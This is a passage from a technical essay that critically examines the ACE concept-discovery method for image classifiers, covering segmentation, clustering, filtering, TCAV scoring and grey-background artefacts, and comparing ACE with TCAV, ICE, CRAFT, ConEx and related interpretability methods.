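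Resizing lets ACE group examples of different sizes. Ghorbani and colleagues found that two car windows, one twice as big as the other, ended up in the same concept. But a segment 33 pixels wide becomes nine times wider, so the network receives a blurred patch with stripes much broader than those in the photograph. Resizing also ignores proportions, which turns a long, thin leg into a squat one. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best with classifiers robust to changes in scale and proportion.

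The ACE experiments use activations from a late layer called mixed_8, which was found to be the best compromise. Earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures, and later ones are better at matching objects. Two more blocks of layers follow mixed_8 before the output, so the logit isn't a linear function of these activations and the TCAV score can fall between 0 and 1.

At mixed_8, each picture has 8 × 8 positions with 1,280 channels, or 81,920 numbers. Snyk's *How to use the tcav.utils function in tcav* reproduces part of what appears to be the script that runs ACE. The script turns on the "channel_mean" option, which evidently averages each channel over the positions and leaves 1,280 numbers. Two patches can then match even if stripes are at the top of one and the bottom of the other.

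ACE treats two patches as similar if the straight-line distance between their activations is small. Comparing pixels directly would work badly because two patches can look the same to a person but differ in every pixel. For example, shifting black and white stripes sideways by one stripe's width turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. A late layer responds more to the presence of stripes than to their exact position, so the activations of the original and shifted patches should be close together.

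Ghorbani and colleagues cite two findings to support this choice. Zhang and colleagues found that distances between the activations of image networks agree well with human judgements of similarity, and Kim and colleagues found that a flat boundary can separate a concept's images from random ones. Neither finding guarantees that every group will make sense to a person. The distances come from the network under study, and two patches with similar activations may have nothing in common that a person would notice.

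### Grouping the segments

Ghorbani and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group each class's segments into 25 clusters, a number the user chooses. The algorithm starts with 25 centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats until nothing changes. For example, to split the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 into two clusters, we might start with centres at 2 and 3. The points 1 and 2 go to the first centre and the other four to the second, so the centres move to 1.5 and 9. Now 3 is closer to 1.5, so it switches clusters and the centres move to 2 and 11. No more points switch, so the algorithm stops.

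They also tried DBSCAN, which finds dense regions, and Affinity Propagation, which sets the number of clusters automatically. Affinity Propagation typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge. K-means worked best, as long as they trimmed the clusters afterwards.

The trimming is necessary because k-means assigns every segment to a cluster, however badly it fits. A tourist's face in one zebra photograph, for example, joins whichever cluster is closest. With 7,250 segments and 25 clusters, the average cluster has 290 members. Ghorbani and colleagues kept only the 40 closest to each centre, so a class retains at most 1,000 segments, or about 14% of the total.

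Each concept is therefore represented by its 40 most typical patches, which should make the folder look more uniform than the full cluster. Forty is fewer than the 60 examples that Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend for a CAV. The patches also may not be independent, because they can include both a large patch of a zebra's flank and two smaller patches from inside it.

### Deciding which clusters to keep

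Some clusters are common in the 50 photographs without being common in the class. If one photograph shows a large lawn, its many similar patches of grass can form a cluster of their own, although no other zebra stands on that lawn. Other clusters have very few members. To remove both kinds, Ghorbani and colleagues kept a cluster only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the discovery images, which means at least 26 of the 50.
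- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the discovery images, which means at least 13, and it has more members than there are discovery images, which means more than 50.
- It has more than twice as many members as there are discovery images, which means more than 100.

The appendix describes these conditions after the trimming, which leaves at most 40 segments in each cluster. If size meant the number of segments left, two of the three conditions could never apply, and the third would be surprisingly hard to meet. Forty segments drawn at random from a cluster spread evenly over all 50 photographs come from about 28 different photographs on average, so even concepts present in every photograph would only just pass, and some would fail by chance.

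Size therefore almost certainly means the number of members a cluster has before trimming, which averages 290. The earlier version had the same mismatch, with size thresholds of 40 and 80 for clusters trimmed to 40. Later work also seems to read the rule this way. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), which presents a newer method for finding concepts, counts a cluster as a concept if it has more than 50 segments and cites ACE for the threshold.

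The table applies the three conditions to invented clusters for "zebra", with both numbers counted before trimming.

| Cluster | Segments | Photographs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped flank | 420 | 46 | Kept: more than half of the photographs |
| Muzzle | 38 | 29 | Kept: more than half of the photographs |
| Water | 70 | 15 | Kept: more than a quarter of the photographs and more than 50 segments |
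| Jeep | 45 | 15 | Dropped: enough photographs for the second condition, but too few segments |
| Fence | 90 | 9 | Dropped: too few photographs, and not more than 100 segments |
| One lawn | 120 | 1 | Kept: more than 100 segments |

The last row shows a gap in the conditions as written. A single photograph yields up to 145 segments, so a lawn that fills most of it can supply more than 100. The cluster passes because of its size, even though it is the kind that the filter should remove. Requiring every cluster to include segments from a minimum number of photographs would close this gap.

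Clusters of average size also pass the filter easily. It mostly removes those well below average, and it doesn't measure whether a cluster matters to the prediction. ACE tests that in the next step by computing a CAV for each remaining cluster and then a TCAV score on new photographs of the class. Finally, ACE sorts the concepts by score and marks those that don't differ significantly from random CAVs.

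### Patches on grey and whole photographs

ACE also needs comparison images to compute these CAVs. In the instructions for the released code, *ACE*, Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) tell users to prepare folders of 50 to 500 randomly selected images from the dataset. They recommend more than 20 folders and use 40 in their example. The instructions don't include a step for cutting these images into patches, so the comparison images appear to be whole photographs.

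The concept examples, however, are enlarged patches with grey around them. The two groups therefore differ in format as well as content, and the CAV can pick up both. Ghorbani and colleagues chose a grey value of 117.5, on a scale from 0 to 255, because Inception-V3's preprocessing turns it into zero. The grey still affects the network, though, because each layer adds constants that produce activations even in a region of zeros, and because the outline where the patch meets the grey is an edge like any other.

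Suppose a layer has three activations, which respond to stripes, grass and flat grey areas. Let the mean activation be $(1, 1, 0)$ for whole random photographs, $(3, 1, 4)$ for striped patches on grey and $(1, 3, 4)$ for grass patches on grey. The differences of means are

$$v_{\text{stripes}} = (2, 0, 4), \qquad v_{\text{grass}} = (0, 2, 4)$$

The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.8, although stripes and grass have nothing in common here. Both vectors point mostly towards grey.

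Now suppose the gradient of the zebra logit is $(1, 0, 0.1)$ for every zebra photograph. Grass has no effect on this logit, but the dot product of the gradient with $v_{\text{grass}}$ is 0.4, so grass gets a TCAV score of 1. If the gradient is $(1, 0, -0.6)$ instead, the dot product with $v_{\text{stripes}}$ is $2 - 2.4 = -0.4$. Stripes then get a score of 0, even though adding stripes alone would raise the logit.

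The checks from TCAV's first stage offer little protection. A linear classifier can separate grey-bordered patches from whole photographs by detecting the grey, so it could reach high accuracy even with 40 patches chosen at random. The significance test may not help either. The released code takes the random images for this test from a separate folder of randomly selected images. If these are also whole photographs, the random CAVs contain no grey component, and a cluster's scores can differ from theirs because of the grey alone.

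It's hard to say how large this effect was in the published results, but it doesn't seem to have determined every score, because concepts within a class scored quite differently. For the European gallinule, a water bird, grass in the background scored 0.73 in the earlier version and parts of the bird scored 0.46. Both concepts consist of patches on grey, so they should have scored about the same if only the grey mattered. However, thin or jagged segments leave more grey than compact ones, which could explain part of the gap.

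A simple remedy would be to cut the random photographs into segments too, resize them and fill the space around them with the same grey. In the example, random patches on grey might have a mean activation of $(1, 1, 4)$. The differences would then be $(2, 0, 0)$ for stripes and $(0, 2, 0)$ for grass, because the grey's contribution cancels. The random CAVs would also have to be trained on grey-padded patches. Another option would be to compare each cluster with segments from the class's other clusters. This would give a relative CAV, whose score would depend on what the other clusters contain.

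This wouldn't remove the grey from the clustering step, which may group segments with similar outlines because they leave similar grey areas. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* mentions later methods that don't need to fill in the area around a patch.

### Applying ACE to another classifier

The code supports GoogLeNet and Inception-V3. For any other network, the user has to write a short wrapper that returns the input size, each class's number, the activations at a chosen layer and the gradient of a class logit with respect to those activations. The code therefore can't be used with a classifier available only through an online service that returns labels. The 2019 settings also need review, because several suit one network and one kind of photograph.

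A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether 50 discovery images would be enough for other datasets. More images give k-means more examples, but they don't help a rare concept pass the filter, because the filter's thresholds rise with the number of images. Suppose a concept appears in 10% of a class's photographs. Among 50 discovery images, it appears in about five and needs more than 100 segments to pass, or over 20 from each photograph that contains it. Among 500, it appears in about 50 and needs more than 1,000 segments, which is still over 20 from each. A user who cares about small, rare features therefore has to lower the thresholds.

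The number of segments per image determines the size of the concepts that ACE can find. Across all three levels, the average segment covers 3/145 of the image, or about 2.1%. *Visual Concept Connectome* (2024) reports similar sizes, with the average ACE segment covering between 1.0% and 2.8% of the image at every layer of four networks. The method introduced in that paper adapts the segments to the layer, and in ResNet50 they grow from 4.2% of the image at the first layer tested to 47.9% at the last. With ACE's 2019 settings, an animal that fills half the image will never be a single segment, so a user who wants such concepts needs a much coarser level, while a user looking for tiny spots in a medical scan needs a finer one.

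Ghorbani and colleagues suggest tuning these settings for each class in future work, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* replaces the fixed levels with Segment Anything, a network trained to outline objects, and bases the number of clusters for each class on the average number of segments the network finds.

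K-means merges different concepts if there are too few clusters and splits one concept into several if there are too many. Ghorbani and colleagues got separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores, and couldn't say whether the network represents them differently or the clusters should be merged. The number of clusters also affects which clusters pass the filter. With 100 clusters instead of 25, the average size before trimming drops from 290 to about 73, so an average cluster no longer passes on size alone.

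In ACE, the layer determines both which segments count as similar and how the class responds to them. In their example command, Ghorbani and colleagues use mixed4c, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, where one would expect more groups based on colour and texture than at mixed_8. Changing the layer therefore changes the concepts, whereas in TCAV the folder of examples stays the same and only its vector and score change. To check whether a score is consistent across layers, a user can keep the clusters found at one layer and compute new CAVs for them at the others.

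The fill colour has to match the new network's preprocessing. Some networks subtract a different average from each colour channel, so a grey of 117.5 would no longer become zero.

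## Judging the concepts that ACE returns

Ghorbani and colleagues want the concepts that ACE returns to have three properties. Meaningfulness requires that each example make sense on its own, as a patch of texture does, unlike a single pixel, and that different people attach similar meanings to it. Coherency requires that the examples of a concept look alike and differ from those of other concepts. Importance requires that the concept's presence be necessary for correctly predicting images in the class. They tested the first two properties with human participants and the third on Inception-V3.

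### Tests with people

In a test of coherency, 30 people looked at six images at a time and picked the one that differed from the rest. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. On average, participants answered 14.9 of the ACE questions correctly (99%) and 14.6 of the Broden questions (97%), compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Scores this close to the maximum can't show which kind of concept is more coherent. They also depend on how different the odd image is, since a patch of sky is easier to spot among five wheels than another car part would be. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) used a harder version to test their own method for finding concepts. Each question showed five crops from images of one class, one of which came from a different concept. Experts in machine learning found the odd one 70% of the time and other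 people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The concepts came from different methods, so these figures can't be used to rank ACE against CRAFT, but they suggest that the 99% partly reflects easy questions. ACE also keeps only the most typical segments in each cluster, which makes the odd one easier to spot.

To test meaningfulness, Ghorbani and colleagues showed participants four segments from one ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, each with the photograph it came from. Participants chose the ACE concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. However, four similar patches look more like a deliberate set than four unrelated ones, whatever they show. Participants might well choose four blurred brown patches over an eye, a leaf, a wheel and a hand, so this question seems to test coherency again.

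Participants then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 of the 30 wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both may be right, but they would lead an analyst to different conclusions about what the classifier responds to. Participants could also see the whole photographs, so some may have named the object instead of what the patches had in common. It's hard to tell whether 56% is high without knowing how often people agree on a word for hand-labelled concepts.

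### Adding and removing concepts

To test how important the concepts were, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 validation images from the 100 classes studied. They cut each image into segments as before and assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then added concepts one at a time, starting with the highest TCAV score, or removed them in the same order. With only the top five concepts present, the classifier reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing the top five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

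Removing five concepts can blank much of a photograph. Suppose a class has 15 equally common concepts, and removing a concept blanks every segment assigned to it. Each pixel lies in three segments, one for each segment size. If all three always belonged to the same concept, removing five concepts would blank a third of the photograph. If they were assigned independently, it would blank $1-(2/3)^3$, or about 70%. The classifier might then fail because most of the picture is missing, regardless of which concepts were removed.

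Ghorbani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the concepts in random order and in reverse order. This tests the TCAV scores better than the 80% figures do, because the number of concepts removed is the same each time. It still doesn't control for area, so the scores would look good if high-scoring concepts tended to cover more of the image. Removing equal areas would be a fairer comparison.

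Blanked photographs are also unlike anything in the training set, so the holes themselves may cause errors. *ConEx* describes this as a problem with pixel-removal tests in general. It adds a test on computer-generated birds, from which a program can remove a beak or tail without leaving a hole.

The TCAV score also doesn't match importance as Ghorbani and colleagues define it, because a small step towards a concept can raise the class's logit even if the concept isn't necessary. Suppose a photograph is classified as "police van" whenever the "police van" logit is above 5. The logo and the wheels each contribute 4 and everything else contributes 3, for a total of 11. Removing either the logo or the wheels leaves 7, so neither is necessary. But if each contribution grows with the amount of the concept, both have a TCAV score of 1.

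A concept can also be necessary and still have a TCAV score of 0. Suppose stripes raise the zebra logit only up to a certain amount, and every zebra photograph is already past that point. Slightly more stripes then make no difference, so the score is 0, but removing all the stripes could still change the prediction to "horse". The removal test comes closer to the definition because it takes concepts away completely, but it removes them cumulatively, so it doesn't show that any particular one of the top five is necessary.

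### Stitched images

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognize a class from its top concepts without the structure of the object. For each class, they made 100 images by placing examples of its four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly in 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% in over half of the classes. Chance is 0.1% with 1,000 classes, not 0.001% as the paper states.

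This result is more convincing than the removal test because a few patches on a blank background should be harder to recognise than a normal photograph. In the removal test, the hole itself can cause an error that looks like evidence for the missing concept. The network can evidently recognise classes such as "zebra" without a head, legs and body in the right places. Ghorbani and colleagues link this to earlier findings that networks can classify images well from small local features and tend to rely on texture. Where the network failed, we can't tell whether it needed the object's structure or the unusual format caused the error.

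The test shows that the patches are sufficient for many images, but the definition requires them to be necessary. It is also weak evidence for the TCAV ranking, because Ghorbani and colleagues don't report results for stitched images made from low-scoring concepts. Almost any recognisable piece of a zebra might do better than 0.1%. The patches also came from training photographs, so the network had already learned from the same pixels in their original setting. Patches from new photographs would be a stricter test.

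### How the concepts fail

Some clusters have no common theme that a person can see. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute these to errors in segmentation, clustering or the similarity measure, or to the network treating things as similar when people don't. They report that such clusters were rare and never among the five most important concepts of any class they studied.

An incoherent cluster with a low TCAV score can still contain a concept that matters to the classifier, though. Suppose half of a cluster shows wheels and half shows sky, with concept vectors $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the vector for the whole cluster is their average, $(1, 1)$. If the gradient of the class logit is $(1, -1.5)$ in every photograph, its dot product with the wheel vector is $2$, so wheels alone would get a TCAV score of 1. The dot product for the mixed cluster is $-0.5$, so its score is 0, and an analyst who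 discards the cluster would miss the wheels.

Duplicate concepts, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea, can take up three places in a list of the top five and push out other concepts. Removing only one of them may have little effect, because the classifier can still use the other two.

Segmentation can also split a concept or merge it with another. One segment may contain only the tyre of a wheel, while another contains the whole wheel and some asphalt. Fel and colleagues point out that ACE must put each segment in exactly one cluster, so the second segment counts as either wheel or asphalt. They add that the user must choose the layer in advance, although features that are separate at one layer can blend at a later one. They also worry about how much information ACE loses when it discards outliers.

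### Tests of ACE by other researchers

Fel and colleagues tested whether ACE's explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. They used an existing benchmark in which participants study images along with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predict its decisions on new images. The score is the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. The three tasks use a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that non-experts find hard to identify, and a classifier that confuses two kinds of fox. The table also includes Grad-CAM, a common type of saliency map.

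| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

ACE helped somewhat with the huskies and wolves, where participants' average accuracy was 71% with ACE and 62% without it. But it helped less than Grad-CAM, the kind of explanation that concept-based methods were meant to improve on. None of the methods clearly helped in the fox task, where people who saw ACE's concepts were right 47% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no explanation.

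*ConEx* reports another study, in which 58 people saw images from five ImageNet classes, each with one concept highlighted, and had to find the matching concept among five from the same class. They considered only about half of ACE's concepts recognisable. With ACE, they chose correctly 58% of the time, far below the 95.6% in the original test, perhaps because they judged each concept on its own instead of comparing it with random segments. Both studies come from researchers who were presenting a competing method, so a test by a group with no method of its own would be useful.

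### Splitting an activation among several concepts

One way to avoid forcing a mixed patch into a single cluster is matrix factorisation, which describes each activation as a sum of several concepts in different amounts. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, call their version ICE. It doesn't cut up the photographs at all. It takes the activations at each position of a late layer and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $V$, which it approximates as

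$$V \approx SP, \qquad S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept vector, and each row of $S$ gives the amounts of the concepts at one position. Because no amount can be negative, concepts add to an activation and never cancel one another.

Suppose three positions have the activations $(2, 0)$ for a wheel, $(0, 3)$ for grass and $(2, 3)$ for a wheel on grass. With two clusters, k-means groups the last two positions around the centre $(1, 3)$, which matches neither of them. Factorisation can reproduce all three activations exactly from the concept vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the third is then 2 units of wheel plus 3 of grass.

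The approximation also lets researchers measure how much information the concepts lose. Zhang and colleagues replaced the real activations with $SP$, ran the rest of the network and checked how often the prediction stayed the same. They compared factorisation with k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative amounts. PCA preserved the predictions best, factorisation did almost as well and k-means did worst.

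They recommend using the last convolutional layer, where the logit is usually a linear function of the activations. The logit is then the sum of each concept's average amount times its weight, plus a constant and the contribution of whatever the concepts don't capture. For example, 3 units of "dog's head" with a weight of 2 add 6 to the logit. The TCAV score at the same layer would be only 0 or 1.

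In one study, 157 participants matched a highlighted part of an image with one of five concepts. Factorisation gave 74% correct matches and k-means 66% for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, 63% and 45% for Inception-V3, and 81% and 79% for a ResNet50 trained on birds. The difference between these two methods was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. PCA preserved the models' predictions best, but its concepts were the least understandable, and it did much worse than factorisation in all three cases.

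These figures don't measure a gain over ACE itself, because the k-means baseline clustered activations from whole photographs. Zhang and colleagues assumed that this was similar to ACE's clustering of segments. *ConEx* tested both ACE and ICE, and ICE scored slightly lower on all four measures of concept quality in all five networks.

CRAFT also uses non-negative factorisation, but on ordinary rectangular crops. Many modern networks are trained on crops, so Fel and colleagues expect them to cause fewer artefacts than segments on a grey background. They also select images by the classifier's prediction instead of the correct label, so that misclassified images are included. In their example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the error to the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in photographs of people shovelling.

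If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer to split the concept into sub-concepts. When people were shown a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, they chose the sub-concept as the better fit about 75% of the time.

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, passes the altered activation through the rest of the network and records the output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

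$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all multipliers except } M_i)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

which is the share of the output's variance that remains on average when every other multiplier is fixed. If $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1, whereas the TCAV score would be 1 for both concepts. But the indices would be the same for $Y = 3M_1 - M_2$, so they don't show whether a concept counts for or against the class.

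When Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the factorised activations, the output fell faster if they followed the order of the Sobol indices rather than the TCAV scores. This test favours the Sobol index, which is itself calculated by reducing concepts in the same activations. The prediction task with people is better evidence. When participants saw only the concepts, their average accuracy on the huskies and wolves was 71% with ACE and 85% with CRAFT, and it reached 94% when they also saw where each CRAFT concept was. The task compares whole methods, so it doesn't show how much the crops, the factorisation or the new score contributed.

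### Checking whether the concepts are enough

A list of high-scoring concepts may still leave out most of what a classifier uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score. They take the dot product of each image patch's activation with each concept vector and set small values to zero. A small network learns to turn these numbers back into activations, and the rest of the original classifier then predicts the class. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the score is

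$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{guessing}}}{A_{\text{classifier}} - A_{\text{guessing}}}$$

If a classifier of 50 animals is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 2% of the time, and predictions from the concepts are right 68% of the time, completeness is $66/88 = 0.75$.

Completeness can reveal concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose an image belongs to a class if it contains a cross or a circle but not both, and each shape appears independently in half of the images. Predicting the class from the cross alone is no better than guessing, so the cross has a completeness of 0, but the two shapes together have a completeness of 1. TCAV would have trouble detecting these concepts, because adding either shape raises the logit when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present. Both shapes would score around 0.5, which indicates no consistent effect.

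Yeh and colleagues divide the total among the concepts with ConceptSHAP, which averages how much completeness rises when a concept is added to each possible set of the others. In the example, each shape gets 0.5. If two concepts are exact duplicates and have a completeness of 0.6, alone or together, each gets 0.3. Three versions of the sea would therefore share the credit instead of each getting a high score.

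Yeh and colleagues also search directly for concept vectors with high completeness, while encouraging each vector to match a group of patches closely and to differ from the other vectors. They tested this on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Participants looked at ten patches for each discovered concept and named the shape the patches shared. They recovered all five relevant shapes with the new method, 3.75 with plain k-means, 3.0 with a version of ACE that used square patches, and 2.75 with a version that used segments.

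Participants largely agreed about which shapes ACE's concepts showed, so most of the clusters were clear. But some showed shapes that had no effect on the labels, which is direct evidence that coherent concepts can be unimportant. However, Yeh and colleagues designed the images for a test of completeness, and only eight people judged each method.

A set of concepts can also have high completeness without being meaningful. Without the step that sets small values to zero, a set of random directions would almost always preserve all of the information if it had as many directions as the layer has channels. Yeh and colleagues therefore treat a complete but incoherent set as a sign that the classifier may use features that are hard to explain. The score also depends on a network trained to interpret the concept values, and this network may combine them in ways the original classifier doesn't.

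### Finding better segments

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, find concepts with Segment Anything instead of SLIC, so their segments can follow the outlines of objects. Testing many combinations of segments on the full classifier would be slow, so they first build a simpler model that imitates it for each image. Their method explains individual predictions, so it doesn't directly replace ACE's list of concepts for a class. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) warns that the method could be misused to explain predictions for medical images in terms of unrelated concepts, such as cats or trains.

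ConEx does produce such a list, but it starts from words that a language model suggests as visual attributes of a class, such as "yellow legs" for a green heron. A segmentation network then searches the class's photographs for these attributes. ConEx discards attributes that appear in less than 15% of the class's images or fail a test of how well they cover the object. It computes each concept vector as the difference in means between 100 segments with the attribute and 100 segments of other concepts.

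Using segments in both groups avoids ACE's problem of comparing patches on a grey background with whole photographs. In convolutional networks, ConEx also avoids the grey background by masking the area outside the segment at every layer and filling a narrow border at the first layer with the average of nearby pixels.

The table gives results for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. MCD generalises ICE and includes a measure of completeness. The first two rows summarise how well the classifier does as concepts are added or removed, and the last two come from the study with 58 people, which didn't include ICE.

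| Measure | ACE | ICE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding concepts (higher is better) | 44.9 | 43.7 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| Removing concepts (lower is better) | 10.8 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Correct matches | 58% | – | 34% | 72% |
| Recognisable concepts | 50% | – | 62% | 70% |

ConEx does best on every measure. MCD beats ACE when concepts are added or removed, but people matched MCD's concepts correctly much less often than ACE's. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* had already pointed out that the MCD work did not measure how understandable its concepts were.

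ConEx also beats ACE, by 0.68 to 0.53, on a new measure of how well concept vectors match unseen segments. This result is less informative because the test computes the segments' activations with ConEx's own masking procedure, which probably favours vectors made the same way.

However, ConEx can only find attributes that the language model proposes. ACE was meant to reveal concepts that nobody would have thought to test, such as the players' jerseys in basketball photographs. ConEx is also less suitable for discovering that a classifier relies on the background, because its coverage test compares the attributes with the outline of the object.

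### One dictionary for many classes

ACE finds concepts separately for each class, so grass may appear as a separate concept in every class of grazing animal. Sparse autoencoders can share concepts across classes. They are small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions at a time. Like factorisation, this allows one patch to contain several concepts, but the dictionary can be much larger because most entries are inactive for any one patch.

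*CFM* (2026) applies this to a vision model that labels image regions by comparing them with text. For each patch, the autoencoder gives the strength of every concept in the dictionary. A concept's contribution to a label is its strength multiplied by the cosine similarity between its dictionary vector and the label's text vector. If "yellow beak" has a strength of 2 and a similarity of 0.3 to "hornbill", it contributes 0.6 to that label. *CFM* can also scale up the concept strengths from patches to individual pixels, which gives finer outlines.

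When the model's score for a label is the dot product of the activation and the label's text vector, and the dictionary vectors have length 1, such contributions add up to the score of the rebuilt activation, apart from a common scale factor and any constant term. They leave out whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. In a classifier like Inception-V3, the same sum works only at a layer where the logit is a linear function of the activations. This isn't the case at mixed_8, where ACE looks for its concepts, so an analyst would still need a separate way to measure how each dictionary entry affects the class score.

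## How the two methods differ on the same classifier

Suppose an analyst wants to know which concepts matter when Inception-V3 classifies an image as "zebra". TCAV can't answer this directly, because it only scores concepts that someone has supplied. The analyst has to guess that stripes matter, collect images of striped textures such as fabrics and wallpaper, and run the test. The result is a score for that concept, such as 0.9 for "striped".

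With ACE, the analyst doesn't have to guess a concept first. The analyst gives it 50 zebra photographs, and it returns up to 25 groups of patches, each with a score but no name. One group might show zebra skin and another grass. Even if the analyst calls the first group "stripes", the shared name doesn't show that the two methods agree. Their scores mean different things because the TCAV folder contains stripes without zebras, while every patch in ACE's group comes from a zebra.

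The TCAV folder of examples doesn't depend on the class, so an analyst can reuse it for other classes. Aslam and colleagues took their "stripes" examples from Broden and tested them for zebras, lions, leopards and tigers. Running ACE on these four classes would produce four unrelated sets of clusters. An analyst can still score one class's clusters for another class, as *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (Sauter, Lodde and colleagues, 2022) did for classifiers of skin tissue. If the zebra-skin cluster also raised the logit for "tiger", the stripes would be a more likely reason than anything found only on zebras.

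### Why a high score for zebra skin says less

A patch of zebra skin shows stripes, but also short fur and perhaps the curve of a flank or part of a mane. A CAV learned from such patches therefore points partly towards zebras in general, and moving that way should raise the zebra logit regardless of what the stripes contribute.

The effect is easiest to see at a layer where the logit is a linear function of the activation, $w \cdot a + b$. If the CAV is the difference between the mean activation of the concept examples, $\mu_C$, and that of the comparison images, $\mu_R$, the sensitivity is proportional to

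$$w \cdot (\mu_C - \mu_R) = (w \cdot \mu_C + b) - (w \cdot \mu_R + b)$$

The right-hand side is the average zebra logit of the concept examples minus the average zebra logit of the comparison images. The TCAV score is 1 if this difference is positive and 0 otherwise. For ACE's cluster, a score of 1 means only that the network gives patches of zebra a higher zebra logit than random photographs, which we would expect of any network that recognises zebras. Ghorbani and colleagues found that patches of zebra skin scattered over a blank background seemed to be enough for Inception-V3 to predict "zebra". For the TCAV folder, a score of 1 means that striped fabrics and wallpaper get a higher zebra logit than random photographs, which we could not have assumed in advance.

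A small invented case shows what the score for zebra skin can hide. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for stripes and one for a horse-like coat and build, with these mean values:

| Images | Stripes | Coat and build |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra photographs | 3 | 3 |
| Striped textures from outside the class | 3 | 0 |
| Patches of zebra skin | 3 | 2 |

The direction from random photographs to zebra photographs is $(3, 3)$. The vector for the outside textures is 45 degrees away from it, and the one for zebra skin is 11 degrees away. If the network recognises zebras by coat and build alone, the gradient of the zebra logit is $(0, 1)$ for every photograph. The sensitivity is then 0 for the outside textures and 0.55 for zebra skin. Zebra skin therefore gets a TCAV score of 1, although the stripes have no effect on the logit.

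A concept close to the class is likely to score high at such a layer, but closeness predicts the score less well further from the output, where the slope differs between photographs. In the earlier version of ACE, the gallinule's own parts scored lower than the grass behind it. Low scores for parts of the object are more surprising than high ones, though the grey around ACE's patches could also have caused the low scores.

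The problem comes from the examples, so it can affect TCAV too. An analyst who fills a "striped" folder with close-ups of zebras will get much the same vector as ACE does. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used photographs of cabs to define an "image" concept for the class "cab", to compare the whole picture with a caption written on it.

Changing the comparison images can remove some of what all zebra patches share. Delzer and Bender recommend taking them from the same class, while *ConEx* uses segments of other concepts. If the other zebra patches in the example have a mean of $(1, 2)$, subtracting it from the zebra-skin mean gives $(2, 0)$, which contains only stripes. This works because coat and build are equally strong in both groups. If the other patches were mostly grass, the coat would remain after the subtraction.

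### The two methods side by side

The table compares the methods as their inventors published them.

| | TCAV | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the concept | The analyst | The algorithm, from photographs of the class |
| Examples | Usually whole images, often from outside the class | Patches cut from the class's own images |
| Name | The analyst chooses it before the test | A person chooses it after looking at the patches |
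| What the method can find | The effect of any concept that the analyst can illustrate | Recurring patches that nobody thought of testing |
| What it can't find | Concepts that nobody tests | Concepts that are absent from the class's images, depend on location or are abstract |
| Whose bias enters | That of the person who picks the concept and its examples | That of the segmentation, the clustering and the person who names the result |
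| Main cost | Collecting examples for every concept | Processing thousands of patches and inspecting up to 25 clusters per class |
| Importance score | The fraction of the class's images whose logit rises with a small step along the CAV | The same |

Ghorbani and colleagues present ACE partly as a remedy for human bias, and Yeh and colleagues warn that concept examples supplied by people might encode confirmation bias. An analyst who expects stripes to matter may collect examples that look especially like a zebra's. ACE removes this choice. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) also credits ACE with using the features of a network trained on ImageNet to match clusters with concepts, which a person would otherwise do by hand. These features group similar patches but don't name them, so the same analyst can still call a cluster "stripes" when "fur" would fit equally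 well.

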